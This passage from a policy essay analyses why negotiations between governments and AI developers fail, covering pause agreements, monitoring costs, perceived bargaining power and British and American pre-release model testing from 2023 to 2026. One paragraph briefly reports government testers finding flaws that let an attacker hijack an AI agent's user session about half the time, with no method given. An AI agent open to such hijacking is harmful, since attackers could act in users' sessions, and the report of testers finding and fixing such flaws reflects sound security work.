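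Five technologies fell into this category, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Five cases are limited evidence, especially since the researchers classified them themselves, but space technology allows a useful comparison over time. Early military satellites were easy to identify, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and much of the economy used satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed.

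Advanced AI looks like a dead-zone technology. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker, and both may use the same data center. A treaty limiting military AI would face both problems. Distinguishing between uses is less of a problem for pre-release testing, because testers can assess what a model can do without establishing who will use it, but they still need access to something the developer wants to keep secret.

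CAISI's tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards show that the two requirements are sometimes compatible. But CAISI is a US agency working mostly with American companies, and a foreign government would probably find it harder to get the same access. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether a state had complied. This might also help with AI testing if both sides trusted the third party to be impartial and keep secrets.

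### How long a pause can last

Some proposals would have countries stop developing more capable AI for a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, catching up would take only 8.6 months if the follower resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the leader would have less time to respond to a later breach.

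At each review date, both countries decide whether to keep pausing. In Gan's example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its program and both get 1.0. Late detection doesn't help the rival, since if the follower cheats after a year and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower has already overtaken the leader.

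Let q be the chance of finding a breach in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which equals the 2.5 from pausing when q is about 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating even if two out of three attempts would succeed. But as the time to respond shrinks, the cost to each country of keeping q at 32% rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.46 after 18 months and 1.80 after two years. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so the countries can no longer sustain the pause after 18.9 months.

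Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit on the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. If restarting takes a month, the limit falls to 14.8 months. Gan concludes that how long an agreement can last depends on monitoring costs and response times as well as the leader's advantage. The payoffs are illustrative, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the exact number of months. The model also leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes, and including them would presumably lower the limit.

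AI chips might make monitoring cheaper. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a processor to the chips that could prove how someone had used them, or block forbidden uses. Inspectors might then need to see less of the work done on the chips. Rival countries would have to trust the processor, so each bloc could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000. Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on such chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions, but countries would still have to track powerful chips that lack the processor.

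Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about restraint in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race, the race would also risk war and loss of control over the AI. Each country should then prefer to hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. Monitoring would only have to reassure each country that the other is holding back, whereas in Gan's model it has to deter a country that would gain by cheating.

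Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous a secret program would be for the country running it. In Gan's example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% when only one country advances. Under the same formula, if that risk were above 34%, successful cheating would be worth less than 2.5, and neither country would want to cheat on a complying rival. Their beliefs about the danger would then matter more than their beliefs about power.

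Greater danger can also weaken enforcement. In a scenario where Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.4 months.

Governments may also fail to respond for political reasons. NIPP (2026), an American defense policy institute, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on treaty violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This account is hostile to arms control, but if it is even partly right, better detection alone would deter less cheating than these models suggest.

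### Approval at home

Negotiators also need their own side's consent. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called the set of deals that a negotiator's own side would approve a win-set. A small win-set can get the negotiator better terms, because they can honestly say that their side would reject a worse deal. It also raises the risk that no deal will be approved.

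In the previous section's first example, an equal split of the gains gave the developer 60 and the government 40. Suppose the legislature would reject any deal that gave the government less than 50. The developer would get only 40 without a deal, so it still has reason to accept 50, and the government gains 10 from the legislature's limit. But if the developer's board also insists on at least 55, no agreement can satisfy both, because they require a total of 105 from a deal worth 100.

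American officials pressed Panama in the 1970s by warning that any new canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Putnam noted that negotiators may bluff about such constraints. They can also misjudge their own side and sign an agreement that it then rejects. He called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. It can happen even when a negotiator has judged the other side's power correctly.

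It isn't always obvious whose approval counts. The White House had no vote in Utah's legislature, yet HB 286 died after a White House office objected to it. A developer may need the consent of its board, its main investors and perhaps the researchers it most needs to keep.

Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can create such a constraint on purpose. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would now be better off not buying than paying more, so if the seller learns of the bet in time, she does best to accept $16,000.

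A developer could commit itself in advance by promising its customers that it will never give anyone its model weights, and accepting penalties if it does. A governor could promise voters to veto any bill that doesn't require outside audits. Either promise might win a concession if the other side heard it before making its own. If both sides made incompatible promises at the same time, they could lose a deal that both wanted. A party that expects the other to yield has more reason to take this risk, so overconfidence can cause a breakdown even when both sides know exactly what they would get without a deal.

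In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by political change in a rival state, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may want a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while states that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

### What a developer can move

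A deal can also fail after it has worked for years. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described this happening to mining and oil companies. Before investing, a company could go elsewhere, so a government that wanted a mine had to offer low taxes. Once the company had dug the mine, it couldn't move it, and the government raised taxes or demanded a new contract. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It is a commitment problem, and a company that foresees it may invest less.

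Data centers are the closest AI equivalent to mines. A developer or its cloud supplier can't move the buildings, the grid connections or a long-term contract for local electricity. It can ship the chips elsewhere, though this takes time and may require an export license. Only some researchers would agree to move. Model weights are by far the easiest asset to move, since anyone with access can copy them over a network, although the law may forbid it. The money a developer spent on training is gone, but the model can earn revenue from almost anywhere.

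A government that hosts a large data center could therefore gain power over the developer that owns it once it is built. This doesn't necessarily help the government obtain testing or disclosure, because the developer may train its most advanced models somewhere else. Most governments have more leverage from controlling access to customers in their countries, which a developer needs both before and after it builds anything.

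Vernon's pattern may also be weaker in industries that keep producing new technology. In a 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries, Stephen Kobrin did not find the steady loss of company power typical of mining and oil. AI developers seem closer to those manufacturers. Officials who have tested this year's model will want to test next year's too, so the developer has something new to bargain with at each release. But it cannot take back what it has revealed, and a government could use information from the first round of tests to demand more in the second.

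Governments also make sunk investments. A ministry that has built its software around one developer's model may find switching expensive, and the developer can then ask for better terms.

### Signs before a breakdown

These theories predict different behavior before talks fail, but some of the public signs can be the same. For example, a developer that refuses to hand over a model may fear exposure, be bluffing about its alternatives, or be waiting for a better offer.

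| Explanation | What one would observe before a breakdown | Beliefs about power that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual optimism | Each side expects to do well without a deal, and their forecasts of the same vote or lawsuit conflict | Each side's estimate of its own no-deal payoff |
| Private information | One side makes a low offer and dismisses the other's warnings as bluff | What the side making the offer thinks the other would get without a deal |
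| Shifting power | The side that expects to weaken acts early, even though both agree on who is stronger now | Forecasts of future power |
| Holding out | Both prefer either version of a lasting deal to none, but repeat the same demands | Who can afford to wait longer |
| Weak enforcement | The parties discuss monitoring or vague principles and hardly bargain over terms | Few |
| Inspection | The main terms are settled, but the parties argue over what inspectors may see | Few, unless inspection would expose a weakness |
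| Shrinking response time | Both sides are complying, but one demands faster detection or an earlier end to the pause | How quickly a rival could catch up |
| Approval at home | Negotiators agree, then a legislature or board rejects the deal | What each negotiator's own side will approve |
| Tied hands | Both sides make public promises that they cannot reconcile | Whether the other side will yield |
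| Obsolescing bargain | A working deal comes under pressure after one side has made an investment it cannot move | Few, because actual power has shifted |

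## Can perceived bargaining power be observed?

Most explanations of failed talks depend on what the parties believed beforehand, but outsiders see only what negotiators wrote, said and did. Negotiators also have good reasons to mislead each other.

*Power Dynamics in Negotiation* (Kim, Pinkley and Fragale, 2005) separates four things that people often call power. Potential power is roughly what a party could achieve, and perceived power is what people think it could achieve. Power tactics are the party's attempts to use or change its power, and realized power is what it ends up getting. In an AI negotiation, outsiders can estimate potential power from revenue, contracts or vote counts, and they eventually see realized power in the agreement. Perceived power is harder to observe. Historians have looked for it in archives and political scientists in data on states, while economists and psychologists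 have mostly asked people about it in experiments.

### What officials wrote in private

Officials are probably most candid when they write to each other in documents they don't expect the other side to read. In *The Weary Titan* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg used British government papers to study how officials judged their country's decline between 1895 and 1905. Britain's lead over its rivals was shrinking on many material measures. If officials had judged by those measures alone, they should have reached similar conclusions at about the same time.

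Friedberg looked separately at Britain's economic, financial, naval and land power, and found that different officials relied on different statistics in each. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, thought the trade figures showed Britain losing ground, while defenders of free trade saw little to worry about. The Admiralty counted battleships. Opinions often changed after a shock such as the Boer War, even though the underlying trends had begun years earlier.

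William Wohlforth reached a similar conclusion about the Cold War in *The Elusive Balance* (1993). The Americans and Soviets often disagreed about the balance of power, and their views of it could change quickly while the material balance moved slowly. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Khrushchev behaved as though the balance had shifted in his favor, although the United States still had far more nuclear weapons.

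These histories are a good reason to treat beliefs about power as separate from power itself, but they also suggest that researchers may have to wait a long time to study those beliefs. Friedberg published more than 80 years after the decisions he described. Wohlforth wrote when the Soviet archives had barely begun to open, so he relied heavily on speeches, published writings and memoirs for the Soviet side. Under the Freedom of Information Act, American agencies can withhold many records of their internal deliberations for 25 years, and private developers don't have to open their files.

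The officials Friedberg studied disagreed with each other, so even a complete archive might not reveal a belief shared across the government. The Commerce Department and the White House could likewise have had quite different views of how much developers needed the government.

### Estimating beliefs from data on states

Statistical studies of war cover hundreds of disputes, too many to reconstruct from archives, so researchers have usually measured material strength instead. The most common measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. The capability ratio is one side's score divided by the total for both sides. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, describes alternatives such as surplus domestic product, which is a country's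 GDP minus what its people need to survive. All of these measures rely on things an outsider can count.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of military disputes barely better than random guessing. They then applied machine learning to the data underlying the ratio and produced a score that predicted outcomes about ten times better. When they repeated an earlier study with the new score, their conclusion contradicted the original one.

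If the ratio is such a poor predictor of who will prevail, it is probably also a poor guide to what well-informed leaders expected. The new score is a better estimate of what a sensible observer might have predicted. But it gives only one forecast for each dispute, and mutual optimism requires two conflicting forecasts. A similar score for AI talks, built from revenue, computing power and legislative votes, would have the same limitation.

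Woosang Kim and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tried to study beliefs more directly in *How Perceptions Influence the Risk of War* (1995). They used a game-theoretic model to predict how each side's view of its opponent would affect the risk of war, then tested the predictions statistically. But they calculated these perceptions largely from data about states, so their measure would not capture a leader's misreading of the situation.

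Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used a cleverer proxy, secret alliances, in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). A state with a secret ally has a reason for confidence that its opponent cannot see. If both states have secret allies, each is likely to think it is stronger than the other realizes. Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely between such pairs.

This is fairly direct evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show that any leader who had this reason to be optimistic was in fact optimistic. States that expect a war may also look harder for secret allies. In AI negotiations, the nearest equivalent might be private information such as a developer's test results for an unreleased model or a government's count of the votes for a bill. Either could matter a great deal, and outsiders would seldom learn about it until much later.

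### Asking negotiators directly

In an experiment, researchers can ask negotiators what they expect and reward them for accuracy. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) paired 98 business students, with one in each pair suing the other for $100,000 over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they failed, the plaintiff received $30,560, which a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. The students didn't know this figure.

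Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award. This guess is close to perceived power in AI talks, because the award determined what both sides would get without a deal. The plaintiff's guess was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

The researchers had also asked the students in 23 of the 49 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated.

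| | No list of weaknesses | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

These differences are large, but only ten pairs never settled, nine of them in the first group. Beliefs about the judge also probably weren't the whole explanation. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a standard model in which a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by at least their combined legal costs. A pair that never settled in the experiment lost $50,000 in fees between them, more than the average gap of $41,800. Many of these pairs therefore seem to have had a settlement available at the start that both sides should have preferred to a trial, given their own forecasts. They may have held out for better terms or disagreed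 about what was fair until they had lost the fees.

The link between conflicting guesses and failure might also have another cause. A stubborn person, for example, might both overrate their own case and refuse reasonable offers. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), an earlier experiment by the same group and Colin Camerer, addressed this by varying when students learned which side they were on. According to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), some students learned their role before reading the evidence, while others learned it only after reading the evidence and making their predictions. About 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Since everyone read the same evidence, knowing their side seems to have changed how students interpreted it.

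The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. One of their statistical tests favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication successful, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

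*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) simulated labor disputes in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' judgments of a fair outcome were more biased.

Two further studies suggest that a record of each side's confidence would leave out other things that affect bargaining. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had pairs divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of a prize. The prize was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. An equal split gave both the same chance of winning, while giving 80 tickets to the player with the small prize made each side's share worth $4 on average. Agreements moved toward this second split mainly when the player with the small prize knew both amounts. Disagreements were more common when the players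 weren't told what the other knew.

A developer might therefore judge its own position correctly and still misjudge the talks, because it doesn't realize how much officials know about its finances. Even a perfect record of how strong each side thought it was would not show this mistake.

Rebecca Wolfe and Kathleen McGinn measured perceived power in *Perceived Relative Power and Its Influence on Negotiations* (2005). Pairs who saw little difference in their relative power reached agreements with greater joint value than pairs who saw a large difference. This result concerns the quality of a deal more than whether one happens, but it fits poorly with the idea that a clear hierarchy always helps.

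Students bargaining for grades or small sums are an imperfect guide to lawyers, officials and chief executives. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) found similar biases in 468 students from 12 American law schools, randomly assigned to represent one side of an injury case. Asking the students to list their case's weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's decision, but not in their views of a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of practicing lawyers with real cases in which a similar exercise didn't work, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in the outcome.

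Outside the laboratory, it is also harder to know whether people mean what they say. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked representatives of both sides which other districts were comparable to their own, since pay in those districts affects what seems fair. As Autor notes, the answers may have been strategic. A union that wanted higher pay had a reason to name well-paid districts whatever it privately thought. A developer answering a survey about its bargaining power would also have a reason to answer strategically.

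### What AI negotiators leave behind

There appears to be no public dataset of what the parties to AI negotiations believed about their power, and no systematic study of those beliefs for even one set of talks. Landeo points out that settlement talks are generally private even in ordinary lawsuits, which are far more numerous. For AI, there is only scattered evidence of varying quality, ranked below from most to least credible.

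| Evidence | Why it may reveal a belief | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Costly acts, such as delaying a release or giving up a contract | A party that expected to do badly without a deal would be less willing to bear the cost | The party may be defending a principle or its reputation |
| Court filings and leaked documents | False sworn statements carry penalties, and people usually write internal documents for colleagues | Lawyers argue for a client, and whoever leaks a document chooses what to leave out |
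| Testimony to legislators | Lying about facts is risky | It is hard to prove that a forecast was insincere, and the listeners may be the other side |
| Public statements | They are plentiful and have clear dates | A bluff costs very little |

Acts that require a sacrifice rank first as evidence because a weak party would struggle to fake them. But an act reflects what a party wants as well as what it expects. Suppose a developer gives up a large government contract because it objects to a condition. It may think the government will soon return with a better offer, or it may expect to lose the money for good and refuse anyway. An outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone, but could learn more if the developer also did something that makes sense under only one explanation, such as keeping a team ready to resume the work.

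Court filings are biased too, because a company that asks an American court for an emergency order usually has to argue that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. This gives it a reason to describe its position without a deal as terrible, whereas in negotiations it would rather appear able to walk away. If a company tells reporters that it hardly needs the government's business and tells a judge that losing it would be a disaster, neither statement should count for much on its own.

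Leaked internal documents may come closest to what Friedberg found in the British archives, though executives who expect a leak or a lawsuit will write more carefully. News reports based on unnamed officials are less reliable than the documents, because the officials may be trying to influence the other side. Such reports should be grouped with public statements unless the journalists saw a document.

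Testimony often reveals more about what a party wants than about what it thinks it can get. The trade group CCIA testified against Connecticut's SB 5 and later requested a veto, which is good evidence that it disliked the bill. Neither action shows whether it expected to win, since requesting a veto takes so little effort that it can be worth doing even when the chance of success is small.

The ranking also needs an exception for statements that hurt the speaker's own position. If a senator threatening developers with a strict bill admits that it doesn't have the votes, the remark is believable because it weakens the threat. Statements to investors deserve somewhat more trust as well, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading them.

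An outsider's estimate, such as a law firm's forecast that Congress is unlikely to pass a bill soon, shows what a careful observer could have known at the time. It can help identify a negotiator who was badly wrong, but only with separate evidence of what that negotiator believed.

### Hindsight and bluffing

The easiest mistake is to infer the two sides' beliefs about their bargaining power from the outcome of the talks. If talks collapse, an observer concludes that both sides must have been overconfident, then cites the collapse as evidence that overconfidence ruins talks. This reasoning is circular, so every collapse will seem to confirm the theory.

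Stark and Milyavsky cite research that compared the last settlement offers in about 2,000 California civil trials with what the parties got in court. Plaintiffs had turned down an offer that was better than the result in 61% of cases, and defendants had done so in 24%. The defendants' mistakes cost more, averaging $1.14 million against $43,100 for plaintiffs. More experienced lawyers did no better.

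Overconfidence probably explains some of the 61%, but a reasonable refusal can also end in regret. Suppose a plaintiff turns down $50,000 because she has a 40% chance of winning $150,000 at trial. Ignoring legal fees, her gamble is worth $60,000 on average, so refusing is reasonable, even though she will regret it 60% of the time. The study also covers only cases that went to trial, so it leaves out equally confident people who settled.

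Babcock and colleagues describe a related problem, hindsight bias, in which people see past events as more predictable than they were. In one experiment they cite, the bias shrank when people had to give reasons why something else might have happened. The same exercise could help with AI cases. Anyone who thinks a developer's statements before a collapse show overconfidence should ask whether the same statements would have looked like shrewd bargaining if the developer had won the concession it wanted.

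Observers also often mistake a bluff for what a party really believes about its power. Threats are no easier to interpret than claims of strength. *The Influence of Power on Negotiation Processes*, a dissertation with an experiment on 294 people, tests a model in which both sides use more power tactics when they see little difference in power between them. If the model is right, a government that issues many threats may think the two sides are about equally powerful, though a casual observer would assume it felt strong.

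It isn't always easy to separate bluff from belief, because people can come to believe their own arguments. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* compared participants' public and private judgments. One of its experiments used participants from a major accounting firm. The public and private judgments were consistent, which suggests that the participants believed their biased assessments. A chief executive who has told the press for months that Congress will never act may eventually plan on that basis.

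It is therefore a mistake to dismiss every confident statement as a bluff. Still, an executive in the middle of talks is usually trying to win a concession, which those participants were not. A confident statement is better evidence of what the speaker believes if they repeat it where being wrong would harm them, or make plans that depend on it.

### How to code the cases

A fair comparison of the AI cases requires fixing the rules before looking at the results. Only evidence dated before the outcome counts. The outcome date is the day the parties signed, the legislature or governor made a final decision, or one side publicly ended the talks. A memo written before that day counts even if it became public years later. Later interviews about what people had been thinking don't count, because people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were and may want credit for a success or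 someone to blame for a failure.

The act that ends the talks doesn't count as evidence either. A developer gives something up by walking out, but it would again be circular to infer from the walkout that the developer felt strong and then use that feeling to explain the walkout.

Each side gets a separate entry because mutual optimism depends on what both sides believed, and journalists often describe only the more talkative side. The entry is "strong" if the side appeared to think that delay or failure would favor it, and "weak" if the side appeared to think that either would hurt it. Where officials or companies on the same side clearly disagreed, the entry should give the view of whoever could approve the deal.

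When evidence conflicts, the more credible kind prevails. A public claim of strength is not enough evidence by itself, but an admission of weakness can be. If there is no credible evidence, or equally credible evidence points both ways, the entry is "not observable". Guessing from the party's size or wealth would be wrong, because the comparison is meant to separate perceived power from actual power.

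The FRONTIER Act shows how strict this is. Lori Trahan's tougher outline of November 2026 is weak evidence that she thought the election had strengthened her, because she risked little by publishing it and could have been making a high opening demand that she expected to lower later. Introducing the bill without her Republican co-author would be better evidence, since she would risk losing his support. Until she does something of that kind, her entry is "not observable". The industry's entry is the same, because its repeated calls for a single national standard show what it wants but very little about what it expects to happen if it doesn't get it.

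## Voluntary testing agreements with the British and American institutes, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted governments and developers at Bletchley Park. They supported government testing of new models before and after release, and Britain founded UK AISI to carry it out. But the participants set no dates and did not decide which models testers would see or for how long, so the summit produced only principles on the four-grade scale.

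A week before the summit, Sunak had given up his main threat by saying that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something nobody fully understood. A developer that withheld a model from testing would therefore lose little more than some goodwill.

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were asking how long the British tests would take and what would happen if testers found a problem. In April Politico reported that UK AISI was struggling to see leading models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg of Meta said that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. He seems to have thought Meta could safely refuse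 Britain. But Meta lost nothing by making the remark or by withholding a model, so the coding rules don't allow a "strong" entry for it.

Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic gave UK AISI a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024.

### Seoul and the first checks

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The deadline puts the Seoul agreement in the second grade, for voluntary agreements with dates or named duties. The wording on outside testing was much looser, because developers only had to consider evaluations by independent bodies or their home governments "as appropriate". American companies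 therefore made no specific promise to Britain about testing.

Four more companies joined later. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, although xAI's was a draft that covered only future models. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company would stop work on a dangerous model.

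In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a full account of its safety testing. Google replied that it was honoring the commitments, but it also told Time magazine that it had given UK AISI the model only after the release. The late access was awkward for Google, though the commitments were worded too loosely to make it a clear breach.

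### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive their major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement that day and said it was important that testing happen at the national level. California's legislature was passing a strict AI bill the same week, so a federal agreement may have helped OpenAI argue against state rules. However, Altman's comment shows only what he preferred, and he made it after the deal, so it doesn't establish why OpenAI signed.

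The agreements outlasted the administration that signed them. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, criticized regulation "used under the guise of national security" when he renamed the institute in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, recalled that observers had expected the renamed institute to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it continued testing. Neither side faced a penalty for leaving, so the change of government could easily have ended the arrangement.

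On 5 May 2026 CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI did not explain in the announcement what had changed, so outsiders can't tell which side got better terms.

A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that the White House was considering a working group with power to review new models before release. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* suggests that the companies signed to avoid something worse. They may have, but three companies and a federal agency can hardly have negotiated these agreements overnight. The companies would have needed earlier warning of the proposal, and there is no public record of what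 they expected. An executive order on AI followed in June.

### What testers receive and what the public learns

NIST says that officials from several agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, which often use models with reduced safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing presumably lets officials compare a model's answers about weapons with secret information that the developer may not see.

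The public learns much less. In May 2024 UK AISI published results for five models without naming them. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each after the model's release. CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but anyone could download those models.

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations shows that developers have given it repeated access. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations were of each kind. NIST also did not list the models, the time testers had or the problems they found, or say how many models reached the public without a government test. Some of the evaluated models were still unreleased in May 2026, but a developer can have many reasons for holding a model back.

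The companies have supplied better evidence that testing has an effect. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A developer is more likely to publicize a flaw it fixed quickly than one it left alone, so these cases probably make the arrangement look more effective than it is.

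If a developer withdraws, neither institute can force it to return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models. In May 2026, CAISI had no permanent basis in law because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have provided one.

### How Washington interrupted Britain's access

In September 2026, Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organizations could use the model. De Zoete added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and was still seeing models that were large jumps in capability. Later that month, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined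 to submit a model.

Politico then reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with Britain's early test of Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing that model.

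Britain clearly wanted to test Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's wishes are less certain. Anthropic had voluntarily shared models with Britain since 2024, which suggests it would have shared this one, but Bloomberg reported that it gave UK AISI no explanation. If Anthropic was willing, another government blocked a deal that both parties wanted, much as the White House had helped stop Utah's bill.

The US government may not have needed a ban, though some outlets later called its request one. Earlier in 2026 it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so the company had good reason to take a request seriously. Sharing the model could now do Anthropic more harm than Britain could make up for. Anthropic and Britain could therefore have failed to reach a deal even if they fully agreed about their relative power.

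On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan confirmed on 12 October that Britain would keep its access, and UK AISI was again testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

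Neither government has said what Washington got in return, and it may have got nothing. If American officials only wanted to look at the models first, they might have finished doing so. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he answered that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit relayed in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The understanding belongs in the third grade because no published terms would stop Washington from making the same request again.

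### Britain's promised law

Britain could also have tried to make testing compulsory. Before it won the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. That November its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law passed within a year would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

Two years later the government still had no timetable for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 will agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Until then he is asking developers to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with evaluations, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

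Twelve days earlier, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had urged the opposite order. It warned that seeking an international agreement must not hold up protections at home, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

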